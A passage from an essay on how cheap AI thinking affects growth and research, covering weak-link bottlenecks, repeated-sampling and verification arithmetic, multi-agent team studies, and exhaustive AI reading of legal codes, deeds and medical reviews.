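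These figures come from the March 2026 draft. By May, Charles Jones was showing 13% for 2040 in the fast case, up from just under 10%. A revision that large within two months suggests that history constrains the forecasts only loosely.

Whether some tasks always need people makes little difference for a long time. In the slow simulation, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3% of tasks look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first economy and slows to the pace at which people improve in the second.

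### Can growth explode anyway?

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) have a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks. This is compatible with the ceilings above, because those apply to a single round of improvement. Suppose better AI raises output by 10%, some of the extra output pays for research, and the research raises output again. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 20%, but if each round adds more than the one before, there is no limit. Bottlenecks make every round's gain smaller, but that alone doesn't determine whether the gains rise or fall from one round to the next.

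Jones and Tonetti calculate a similar measure for their own model, a number that must exceed 1 for growth to explode. It is 0.95 in the slow simulation, just below that threshold, and 2.06 in the fast one. In the slow simulation, growth would eventually reach 19% a year after a transition lasting many generations, and lowering the measure to 0.90 would reduce that rate to 9%. Even in the fast simulation, growth takes about 40 years to explode, because people have to do the remaining weak-link tasks until machines can.

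In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Charles Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. His forecast is higher mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about how quickly machines will take over the remaining human tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti, they have been taking over about 1.7% of those tasks each year in private business. At that rate, they would need 41 years to take over half, which is roughly the share needed for Benjamin Jones's tenfold acceleration. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, they would need 17 years. The data end in 2023 for private business and in 2017 for the computer industry, so neither rate covers much of the period in which AI has been able to write software or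 carry out research tasks. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, which favours the critics, although researchers had chosen which tasks to hand over. A reader who accepts the weak-links formula can still expect very fast growth if the list of human steps shrinks quickly.

### What scientists report

Research is a good place to test these models, because scientists were early users of AI and much of their work happens away from a computer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain with records of how people use Google's Gemini models. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

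If the scientists work 45 hours a week, research that used to take 45 hours now takes 38, so they can do about 18% more in the same week. That is a useful gain, but far below any of the ceilings. The figure also relies on their own estimates of their time, and an extra hour helps less if they are short of laboratory space.

Many of them do seem to have run into such a shortage. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to experiments and validation. Software maintainers have a similar backlog of flaws that AI has found but nobody has fixed.

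The backlog helps us choose between the two formulas. In Benjamin Jones's model, a lab moves its money to the slow steps as soon as the fast ones become cheap, so unfinished work shouldn't pile up for long. A growing backlog suggests that labs haven't moved their money or can't buy what they lack. For now, the formula without the square is probably the better guide for many labs. But the longer list may instead just give labs a better choice of ideas, and the survey can't rule that out.

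Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, although in a survey they rated generating ideas and collecting data as the most important parts of their work. They hardly used it for the tasks AI is least able to do, which include most physical tasks.

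The same researchers estimated what AI could do for each field. In statistics and computer science, AI's present abilities would roughly double research output, and automating every step that isn't physical would multiply it by at most 15 or 16. They present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. The doubling is much more than the 18% implied by the hours saved, perhaps because the researchers could assume in a scenario that scientists already use AI wherever it would help. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work holds back progress in biology and chemistry.

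In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use of AI. The scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. So AI adds some work even at the steps it speeds up.

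### Spending thought on the steps that remain

Working through a backlog of hypotheses is partly a matter of choosing which to pursue, and that choice is cognitive work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how this selection begins long before anything reaches a laboratory, because simulations and model calls also use resources. The sensible order depends on how plausible each idea is, what resources testing it would take and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

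Suppose a lab can run 20 experiments a year, each testing one idea, and one idea in 20 is right. It makes one discovery a year. If AI compares a thousand ideas with the published evidence, and four of the 20 it ranks highest are right, the lab makes four discoveries with the same equipment and staff. Experiments are still the bottleneck, but each one yields four times as many discoveries on average. This works only where AI can use existing evidence to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. In particle physics, where the theories fit the available data about equally well, ranking a thousand more of them would achieve little.

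AI can also do some of the checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders, and says peer review will need help to cope. Human constraints may be the hardest to predict. AI can draft a trial application in an afternoon and perhaps design a trial that needs fewer patients, but the regulator decides how long to spend reviewing the application, and patients decide whether to enrol.

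The table sorts the bottlenecks by their current status. "Removed" means that the cost of thinking no longer determines whether a project goes ahead, although the work may still need review.

| Bottleneck | Status | What cheap thinking changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and sorting large collections | Removed | A small model reads a page for a fraction of a cent | Human review of the finds |
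| Routine calculation and data analysis | Removed | Scientists already hand much of it to AI | Deciding what to analyse |
| Producing hypotheses | Removed | AI can suggest far more than a lab can test | Choosing among them |
| Long, open-ended research tasks | Partly bypassed | Agents finish some of them without help | Frequent failures, and the cost of finding them |
| Checking answers | Partly bypassed | Programs can check some kinds of result | Results that only an expert or an experiment can check |
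| Slow experiments | Partly bypassed | Better choice of experiments, predictions in place of some measurements, faster methods | The time that cells, animals and patients take |
| Missing data | Partly bypassed | More use of old data, better instruments | Building the instruments and running them |
| Law, consent and habit | Partly bypassed | Faster paperwork, better trial designs | Other people's decisions |
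| Chaotic systems | Untouched | Forecasts that reach slightly further at best | Small errors that grow until the forecast is useless |
| Physical law | Untouched | Designs that come closer to the limits | The limits |

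## What makes a strategy gain from more and more thinking?

Some jobs can benefit from a thousand times more thought than they get now, while others gain little after an hour. Reading another million deeds will turn up more covenants, but a hundredth meeting will do little to help a committee choose a logo. Five properties of the work seem to explain most of the difference.

### Five properties

A strategy is more likely to gain from more thinking if the work divides into parts, as a broad web search does. Anthropic built a research system in which several subagents each explore one aspect of a question and pass the important findings to a lead agent. A game of chess doesn't divide like this, because nobody can choose move 20 before seeing the reply to move 19.

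Answers should also be easy to check. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. They wrote 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. A computer can test a compiler by using it to build the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and this one passed. By contrast, a 30-year forecast of pension costs can't be fully checked until the 30 years have passed.

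A strategy gains from more thinking only if its errors are tolerable or something catches them. A model that suggests titles for a book can be wrong 99 times out of 100 and still be useful, since rejecting a bad title takes a second, but an agent that pays a company's bills can't work at that error rate.

A strategy gains more from extra thinking when the work needs little input from the outside world. A machine can spend all night fitting shapes into the smallest possible box, because it needs only the shapes and a program that measures the box. More thinking helps less with comparing two fertilisers, because the results take a growing season to arrive.

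Finally, someone must be able to write down the context the task requires. A translator of technical manuals can work from a glossary and earlier translations, but a manager deciding which of two feuding colleagues should lead a project relies on years of observation that nobody has recorded.

Easy checking is probably the most valuable of the five, because a good checker makes repeated attempts worthwhile and errors tolerable.

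### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p* (now a chance of success, not the price of an hour). Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a *p* of 1%, this gives:

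| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

Given 300 attempts, an approach that nearly always fails therefore becomes one that nearly always works. But the formula gives only the chance that at least one answer is right, and that answer still has to be identified. On average, 300 attempts produce three right answers and 297 wrong ones. A checker that wrongly passes 1% of the wrong answers lets about three of them through, so an answer that passes is about as likely to be wrong as right. More attempts don't improve these odds, because 3,000 would produce about 30 right answers and about 30 wrong ones that pass. If the checker is an expert who needs ten minutes for each answer, checking all 300 takes 50 hours.

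The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose the 1% averages two kinds of problem. On half the problems, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and on the other half the model lacks an idea it needs and always fails. With 300 attempts at each problem, the model would solve almost all of the easier half and none of the harder half, for a total of about 50% instead of 95%, and another 10,000 attempts would add almost nothing.

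### A hundred real cases in a million

Exhaustive coverage has a similar problem with false alarms. Suppose a model screens a million candidates, of which 100 are real cases, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces about 10,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real cases. A second check that also wrongly flags 1% of false cases cuts them to about 100, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's.

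| | Real cases | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one check | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| After two independent checks | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After three independent checks | 100 | 1 | 99% |

A person who spends three minutes on each flag would need about 505 hours to review what remains after one check, but only 10 hours after two. The second check also takes little compute, because it covers 10,099 items instead of a million. The table is calculated as if no check misses a real case. If each missed 10%, two checks would leave 81 of the 100 real cases and three would leave 73, so extra checks are a poor idea where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

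The benefit of a second check depends on it making different mistakes from the first. Suppose half of the false alarms contain something that fools both checks, as a street called White might fool two keyword searches for racial covenants. Then about 5,000 of those false alarms pass the second check, along with 50 of the others, and only 2% of the remaining flags are real. Running the same model again with the same instructions risks repeating its mistakes.

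A formula from survey statistics measures how much such overlap costs. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use it to convert a group of agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where *N* is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0, every agent counts in full. If it stays at 0.5, two agents count as 1.33, thirty count as 1.94, and no number of them ever counts as more than 2.

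Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of up to thirty agents, mostly running small open models. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents produced no more variety in their answers than one agent. On arithmetic word problems, thirty agents that each reconsidered alone had about as much variety as six independent ones, but debate reduced this to the equivalent of 1.8. Debate improved accuracy, but so did a placebo that showed each agent answers to other questions, which suggests that the benefit came mostly from reconsidering. Among the changes they tried, only mixing models from different families raised the limit on variety. A second check should therefore use a different model, or better still a different kind of evidence. Larger models may behave differently, but this precaution is easy to take.

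### Ten thousand samples

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the classic study of repeated attempts, though its models are very weak by today's standards. It measured "coverage", the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

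That is impressive, but far below what the simple formula predicts. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, while the formula predicts 86%. Problems differ greatly in difficulty, so the average *p* predicts results poorly beyond the first few attempts.

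Brown and colleagues found that a different curve often fits:

coverage ≈ exp(*a* × *k*^*b*)

where *a* and *b* are negative numbers fitted to the data. Over a wide range, this means that each tenfold increase in attempts adds a roughly similar number of percentage points. Drawing the curve through the two DeepSeek results gives about 70% for 2,500 attempts, so the next 14 points would cost nine times as much as everything before them.

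Several attempts with a cheaper model can solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. One attempt per fault solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The software faults came with tests that could identify a working repair. Brown and colleagues had no such tests for a set of mathematics problems, so they chose among the answers by majority vote or by using another model to score them. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the share for which these methods selected the right answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote selects the most common answer, so it can't find a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

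Even the automatic checkers had faults. For 11.3% of the software problems, the same repair could pass the tests on one run and fail on another. In the programming contest, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

### Longer runs and teams that talk

Independent attempts can't learn from each other's failures. An agent that works for longer can learn from its own mistakes, and agents in a team can also learn from each other's. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with independent attempts. The teams had no leader. Each agent had to claim a distinct approach, post its results to a shared log, and adopt another agent's method only if it was clearly better.

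The tasks were playing unfamiliar grid games without instructions (a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3), packing Tetris-like shapes into a small box, and shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits.

| Task | Best result from independent agents | Best result from a team |
|---|---|---|
| Games solved, three agents | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Games solved, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing score, 3 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
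| Packing score, up to 72 hours, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing score, up to 72 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Size of digit program, 96 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

On the games, it took 13 independent agents to match the solve rate of the team of three, and 33 to match that of the team of five. The digit program was also 20% smaller than the best one a person had made.

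Letting a single agent work longer helped much less. Giving a single Sonnet agent 72 hours instead of three raised the best packing score only from 0.883 to 0.891. In one of the games, a team of five agents reached the end in 15% of trials, and five agents working independently did so in about 8%. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves never reached the end.

The log of the record packing run shows how sharing helped. One agent thought of placing each piece where it touches as many others as possible, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. A teammate read the description, wrote a faster program from scratch and raised the score above 0.90. A third agent then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The best of the agents working alone had also tried placing pieces by contact, but made much less progress in the same three hours.

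These gains have limits. The game results come from four of the 25 games, because most of the rest were too hard for Sonnet 4.6 with or without a team. Newer models solve the benchmark easily. Sharing was also a disadvantage at first, and independent agents were ahead until each had written about 400,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues split the normal number of moves equally among five agents, the team did worse than one agent with all the moves.

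The tasks where talking helped also all had a clear score. On command-line tasks that gave no reliable sign of progress, a team of two did no better than two independent agents. The score probably explains why talking helped here but not in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates. It lets an agent see when a teammate has found something better, while an agent in a debate sees only that others disagree.

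Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of work in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, holding the tools and total computing budget constant. Compared with a single agent, team results ranged from 80.8% better, on financial analysis that divides into separate questions, to 70% worse, on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task set, since there was less left to gain and coordination still used part of the budget. By their measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work before combining it.

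Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is a rough guide. But it fits Park's results, where teams made the biggest difference on games that a single agent almost never solved.

Adding more copies of the same agent tends to help little and can reduce performance. When identical agents vote on an answer, the gain from each extra voter falls quickly towards zero, according to *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026). *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises to a peak and then falls as agents interfere with each other, while token use grows with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning there was no useful peak, and going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by 27%.

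### Doing the same work twice

People who work side by side usually choose different tasks without much discussion because their skills and habits differ, but copies of one model often choose the same task. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another trial, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

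In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such collisions. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming jobs. When the researchers divided up the jobs in advance, the median team finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. When the agents had to divide the jobs among themselves, the median team was only 0.88 times as fast as one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, started jobs before the pieces they needed existed, and spent whole rounds discussing who should do what. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The one advantage of self-organised teams was that fast agents could pick up work from slow ones.

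Some tasks can't start until others finish, however a team is organised. In one version of the experiment, 16 of the 20 jobs depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits even a perfect team of five to 1.19 times the speed of one agent on that version. When the work was assigned in advance, teams averaged 1.13 times the speed of one agent, which is most of the possible speedup, but they used 5.83 times as many tokens.

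Coordination gets harder quickly as teams grow. Five agents form ten pairs that might need to talk, and a thousand agents form 499,500. One remedy is to have agents read and write to a shared record instead. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a test in which 1,000 agents had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check step by step. Anthropic reported in September that dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had already done this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. That team's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what was finished. They succeeded after moving to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and listed which were ready to prove.

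The 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, had no such platform. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log completed work. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, with a third as many tokens. Team size can't explain all of the improvement, because these agents also ran a newer model and started with 47 proved results from the earlier run. But the test shows that 1,000 agents can work on one project without being overwhelmed by messages, provided the project divides well and a computer checks every piece.

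Newer models may also be getting better at sharing work. In 12-hour trials, Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the final program fell steeply as the teams grew. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still had a high share of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, though, and it is hard to check automatically whether a game is fun.

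Better coordination might still mostly increase speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argues that large groups of agents solve many problems faster but gain much less ability to solve harder ones. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Experiments also need chips and time, so the gap partly reflects limits on those resources.

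The best counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI solved with a team of 10,000 agents. They took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), or about 100 years of combined running time. We don't know whether 100 agents would have solved it in a few months. Park's results go against the strong form of Naam's claim, because 64 solo attempts at one game all failed while a team of five solved it 65% of the time. But five agents are far fewer than a million, and Naam himself says the data are limited.

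### Context that nobody has written down

Many people who can get AI to do a lot of thinking for them can't find much use for it. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern argues that this often has little to do with the quality of the AI. He suggests asking whether you could hand the task to a person who worked for free, had amnesia and could communicate only by email. If not, a cleverer model won't help much either, because the hard part is explaining everything it would need to know.

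His own example is a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are petting them. He valued the finished piece at about $100 and thought the advice from several models (the best of late 2024) contributed less than 5% of that. The models already had the relevant facts about cats but no information about his earlier essays, his collection of clippings, his style or where the piece belonged on his website. By the time he had supplied all that, there was little left for them to do.

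Organisations face the same difficulty, having arranged their work around people because only people were available. A long-serving employee keeps much of the context in their head and may have good reasons not to write it down. Gwern mentions workers whose careers depend on nobody reading certain data.

To apply his test to newly viable strategies, we should consider what we would do with ten thousand free assistants instead of one. A single assistant would be of no use to Santa Clara County, which needed 1.4 million hours of reading. The answers change with the larger number because people rarely think of delegating jobs of that size.

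Gwern also gives the main reply to his own objection, which is to redesign the work. He thought even the models of the time could probably have written the cat essay if they had been trained on his site, had access to his clippings and could edit his files directly. He would then have typed one sentence and approved the result. At $100 an essay and about ten such ideas a month, he could easily have spent $1,000 a month on AI instead of the $50 he was spending.

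De Prony's planners did much the same when they reduced the mathematics to sheets that his adders could fill in. The 1,000 agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem began with definitions and a list of 60 statements to prove, each with a one-line description. In both cases a few experts explained the work once, and many people or agents could then use the explanation.

Redesign takes a fixed amount of work up front, so it is worthwhile only for tasks that recur or come in bulk. If Gwern took 100 hours to prepare his files and valued his time at $50 an hour, the $5,000 would be far too much to spend on one essay, but ten essays a month would cover it in five months, not counting the cost of the AI. Some context would still be hard to write down in advance. The manager with two feuding colleagues could write a few pages about them, but probably doesn't know which of a thousand small observations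 matter until the question comes up.

Even when all the information is written down, agents can fail to use it if it is scattered among them. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that those known to all four favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models only 17% to 36%, because the agents relied on the facts they all had and failed to share or insist on those that only one of them had. Splitting a job among many agents therefore works best when each part needs only a little of the context, as reading a page of deeds does.

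## What becomes possible when everything can be read?

Just finding out what the law is can be hard, and *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the 1970s Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, hired a large group of students to look for sex discrimination in the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes. They searched for 59 key words, and lawyers used the resulting list as a blueprint for equal-rights lawsuits, although it wasn't exhaustive. In the 1980s the Department of Justice tried to count federal crimes and gave up after two years.

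People who can't read everything can take a sample or search for key words. If someone reads a random 1% of the Code and finds 20 crimes, the Code probably contains about 2,000. But the other 1,980 are still unidentified, and Congress can't repeal a provision that nobody has found. A key word search covers the whole text, but it finds only wording that someone thought of in advance.

### Whole legal codes

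Stanford RegLab's Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, has a language model read provisions one by one. Statutes are awkward to read in pieces, because a clause may finish a sentence that began in a parent section and use terms defined in a distant chapter. STARA therefore splits a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words and adds to each one its headings, the relevant definitions and the beginning of any unfinished sentence. The model then compares each piece with the user's description of what to look for. To save computing, users can first discard pieces that match none of a broad set of keywords.

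Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, tested STARA on federal crimes. Of the provisions it picked out, 98% were really crimes, compared with 58% when the model had only the raw text and basic instructions. STARA found nearly all of the 1,469 provisions on the best earlier list, which researchers had compiled using key phrases, plus 514 that the list lacked. The House clerk's list of sections requiring agencies to report to Congress had 1,449 entries, and STARA found 5,365 more.

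General research agents did much worse. OpenAI's Deep Research found 4% of the known crimes and Google's version found 14%. Companies design such tools to gather and summarise some relevant sources, not to check every item. These were the tools of early 2025, and today's agents might do better.

San Francisco's codes and resolutions run to 16 million words, and nobody had a complete list of the city's commissions and advisory bodies. STARA, an AI system, found all 111 known bodies and 33 others in 20 minutes, using 86 cents of computing. Two city employees spent about two hours searching and found 60% and 86% of the known bodies in the part they covered. Surani and colleagues estimate that a full search by hand would have taken 8 to 13.5 hours and cost about $3,000. That is more than $220 an hour, so the cost estimate may be too high. The city could have afforded even $3,000, so the main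 gain was a more complete list.

Finding every report that city law requires was a bigger job. City Attorney David Chiu said the code is so long that "it's likely a project we would never have undertaken" without STARA. The search found 528 requirements, including a report every two years on newspaper racks. City lawyers checked every result by hand and asked departments which reports they still needed. Of the 488 requirements the city could amend, they proposed to scrap 140 and lighten 34, according to Apolitical, a website for public servants.

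The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, took about a year to pass the changes, which by then filled a 362-page ordinance. In June, the local news site Mission Local (2026) reported that Supervisor Myrna Melgar had questioned whether the city should stop tracking whether women earn as much as men. Several supervisors and the board's clerk said they couldn't make sense of all the changes, and Melgar used Anthropic's Claude to understand them. The board delayed the vote for two weeks and restored some requirements, including reports on sexual harassment and the sharing of domestic violence data. It then passed the ordinance 7 to 4, according to Mission Local.

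One of the remaining changes cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Melgar agreed with the substance of the ordinance but voted against it because she thought dropping a report was a policy decision that deserved a fuller process. STARA made the requirements easy to find, but elected officials still had to decide which ones mattered.

Comparing the laws of different states is harder. Federal lawyers spend over six months each year compiling the states' rules on unemployment insurance. Emaan Hariri and Daniel Ho of Stanford turned that compilation into a test for AI systems, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from it to compare three newer tools. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis scored 58% and 64%, and STARA scored 83%.

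Many of STARA's apparent errors turned out to be omissions by the federal lawyers. For example, the lawyers had listed ten states with programmes or laws that let unemployed people start a business while receiving benefits. STARA missed one of the ten but found five others. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, concentrated their corrections on its answers, so the 92% isn't directly comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

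### What the deeds contained

The Santa Clara search found about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants. Lawyers have confirmed more than 4,500 of them, Surani and colleagues report. Los Angeles County, by comparison, hired a contractor for $8 million to do a similar search using keywords over seven years.

The results also showed historians that ten developers were responsible for about a third of the county's covenants. The city of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold at least 50 burial plots for white people only, although historians usually describe covenants as private discrimination that replaced official segregation. A good sample might have revealed the role of the large developers, but it would probably have missed the cemetery, and most homeowners would have learned nothing about their own deeds.

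The model raised no false alarms in testing, but it raised some in the full run. In the 1970s some deeds began to include clauses that banned racial discrimination, and the model flagged these as racial covenants. It had never seen such a clause, because the county's test pages all came from before the 1940s. The model usually gave these mistakes lower confidence scores, so the team removed most of them by keeping only results that scored at least 75%. In a random sample of 200 of the remaining results, two were wrong.

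### Redoing medical reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a medical question and combine the results. Reviewers screen thousands of titles and abstracts, extract numbers from the studies that qualify, and judge how much to trust each one. Many reviews take over a year.

Christian Cao and colleagues built otto-SR, a system that uses language models for all three tasks. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares it with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 records from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged, while the human reviewers kept 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the rest. In a data extraction test of 4,495 items, 93.1% of otto-SR's answers were right, compared with 79.7% of the human reviewers'. More experienced reviewers might have done better.

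The team then had otto-SR redo and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation whose reviews doctors and governments use. It processed 146,276 records in two days. The same work would have taken people about 12 work-years, according to a conference version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, because otto-SR was also updating them.

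Two people checked every discrepancy. With the verified data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, and one lost its significant result. A small change in an estimate can change whether a result is significant. Hamilton and colleagues repeated the steps of published reviews by hand and often got inconsistent results, but the differences seldom changed the combined estimates meaningfully.

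Other systems reject far fewer irrelevant studies than otto-SR. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI-assisted screening rejects 44.2% to 80.9% of irrelevant studies. At those rates, people would have to look through between 28,000 and 82,000 irrelevant records from the 12 Cochrane reviews, compared with about 3,100 at the rate from otto-SR's first test.

The guide also warns that AI sometimes invents numbers during data extraction, and that these can end up in the combined result. Omissions may be a bigger problem. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports 164 extraction errors by an older OpenAI model, of which 83 were omissions and 14 were inventions. A person can catch an invented number by looking it up in the paper, but has to read the paper to notice an omission.

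Some reviewers have gone further and had AI do the screening, data extraction and appraisal for a new review. In *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, the extracted data matched a reference standard on 85% to 100% of records, depending on the kind of information. But that standard also came from machine readings of the same papers, so if the machines made the same mistake, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

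Cochrane is proceeding cautiously. *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, a comment by people evaluating these tools at Cochrane, argues that specialists still have to choose meaningful questions, judge relevance and interpret the results. Cochrane shortlisted nine AI tools from 48 submissions and ranked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge highest, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test such methods within Cochrane's own reviews. These tests should be a better guide to everyday use than tests on finished reviews.

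### Checking thousands of papers

Two or three people typically review a scientific paper before publication, and few people check it line by line afterwards. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 published AI papers, looking only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second copy tried to remove the false alarms.

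The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flags and agreed with 263, or 83.2%. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60%.

If those rates hold for the whole collection, the checker raised about 11,650 flags, of which 9,700 were real mistakes and 2,000 were false alarms. It also missed about 6,500 mistakes. These are rough estimates, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

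Most of the mistakes were minor, but some could mislead a reader, such as a dataset described as 100 times its real size. The system could also propose a correct fix for about three-quarters of the mistakes. Human reviewers are a weak alternative. *FLAWS* (2025) points out that experts in controlled studies have missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance.

Reading a paper is still very different from reproducing its results. A model can flag a percentage that doesn't match its table, but fabricated data with consistent arithmetic would pass this check. Detecting the fabrication may require the original data or a new experiment.

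### Drugs that nobody owns

Once a drug's patent expires, any manufacturer can make a cheap copy. The drug might treat a disease that nobody has tested it against, but a company that paid to find out would have to share the new sales with its competitors. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and would bring patients $100 million in benefits, but the company running it could earn only $2 million. The trial is worthwhile for society, but the company won't run it. *V* in the threshold formula therefore depends on who is paying.

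In *The Emerging Cognition Surplus*, Pesce calls such projects "economic orphans". His other example is a programmer who spent about $260 on AI to remove restrictions that had made an Amazon tablet useless to him. The programmer could see at once that the tablet worked, but a possible new use for a drug is much harder to check.

Every Cure, an American non-profit, uses AI to score how well each approved drug might treat each known disease. A common way to do this starts with a network of links between drugs, proteins, genes and diseases. A program learns what the links look like for treatments that already work, then scores every other drug-disease pair by how closely it resembles them. Specialists examine the highest-scoring pairs.

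Scoring narrows the search enormously but leaves a lot to test. In an invented example, 3,000 drugs and 10,000 diseases make 30 million pairs, of which 3,000 would work. The top 1% of scores includes 2,400 of the pairs that would work, but they are mixed in with so many others that fewer than one in 100 of its 300,000 pairs would work. Even if specialists could reduce these to 100 excellent candidates, an organisation that could fund five trials a year would need 20 years to test them all.

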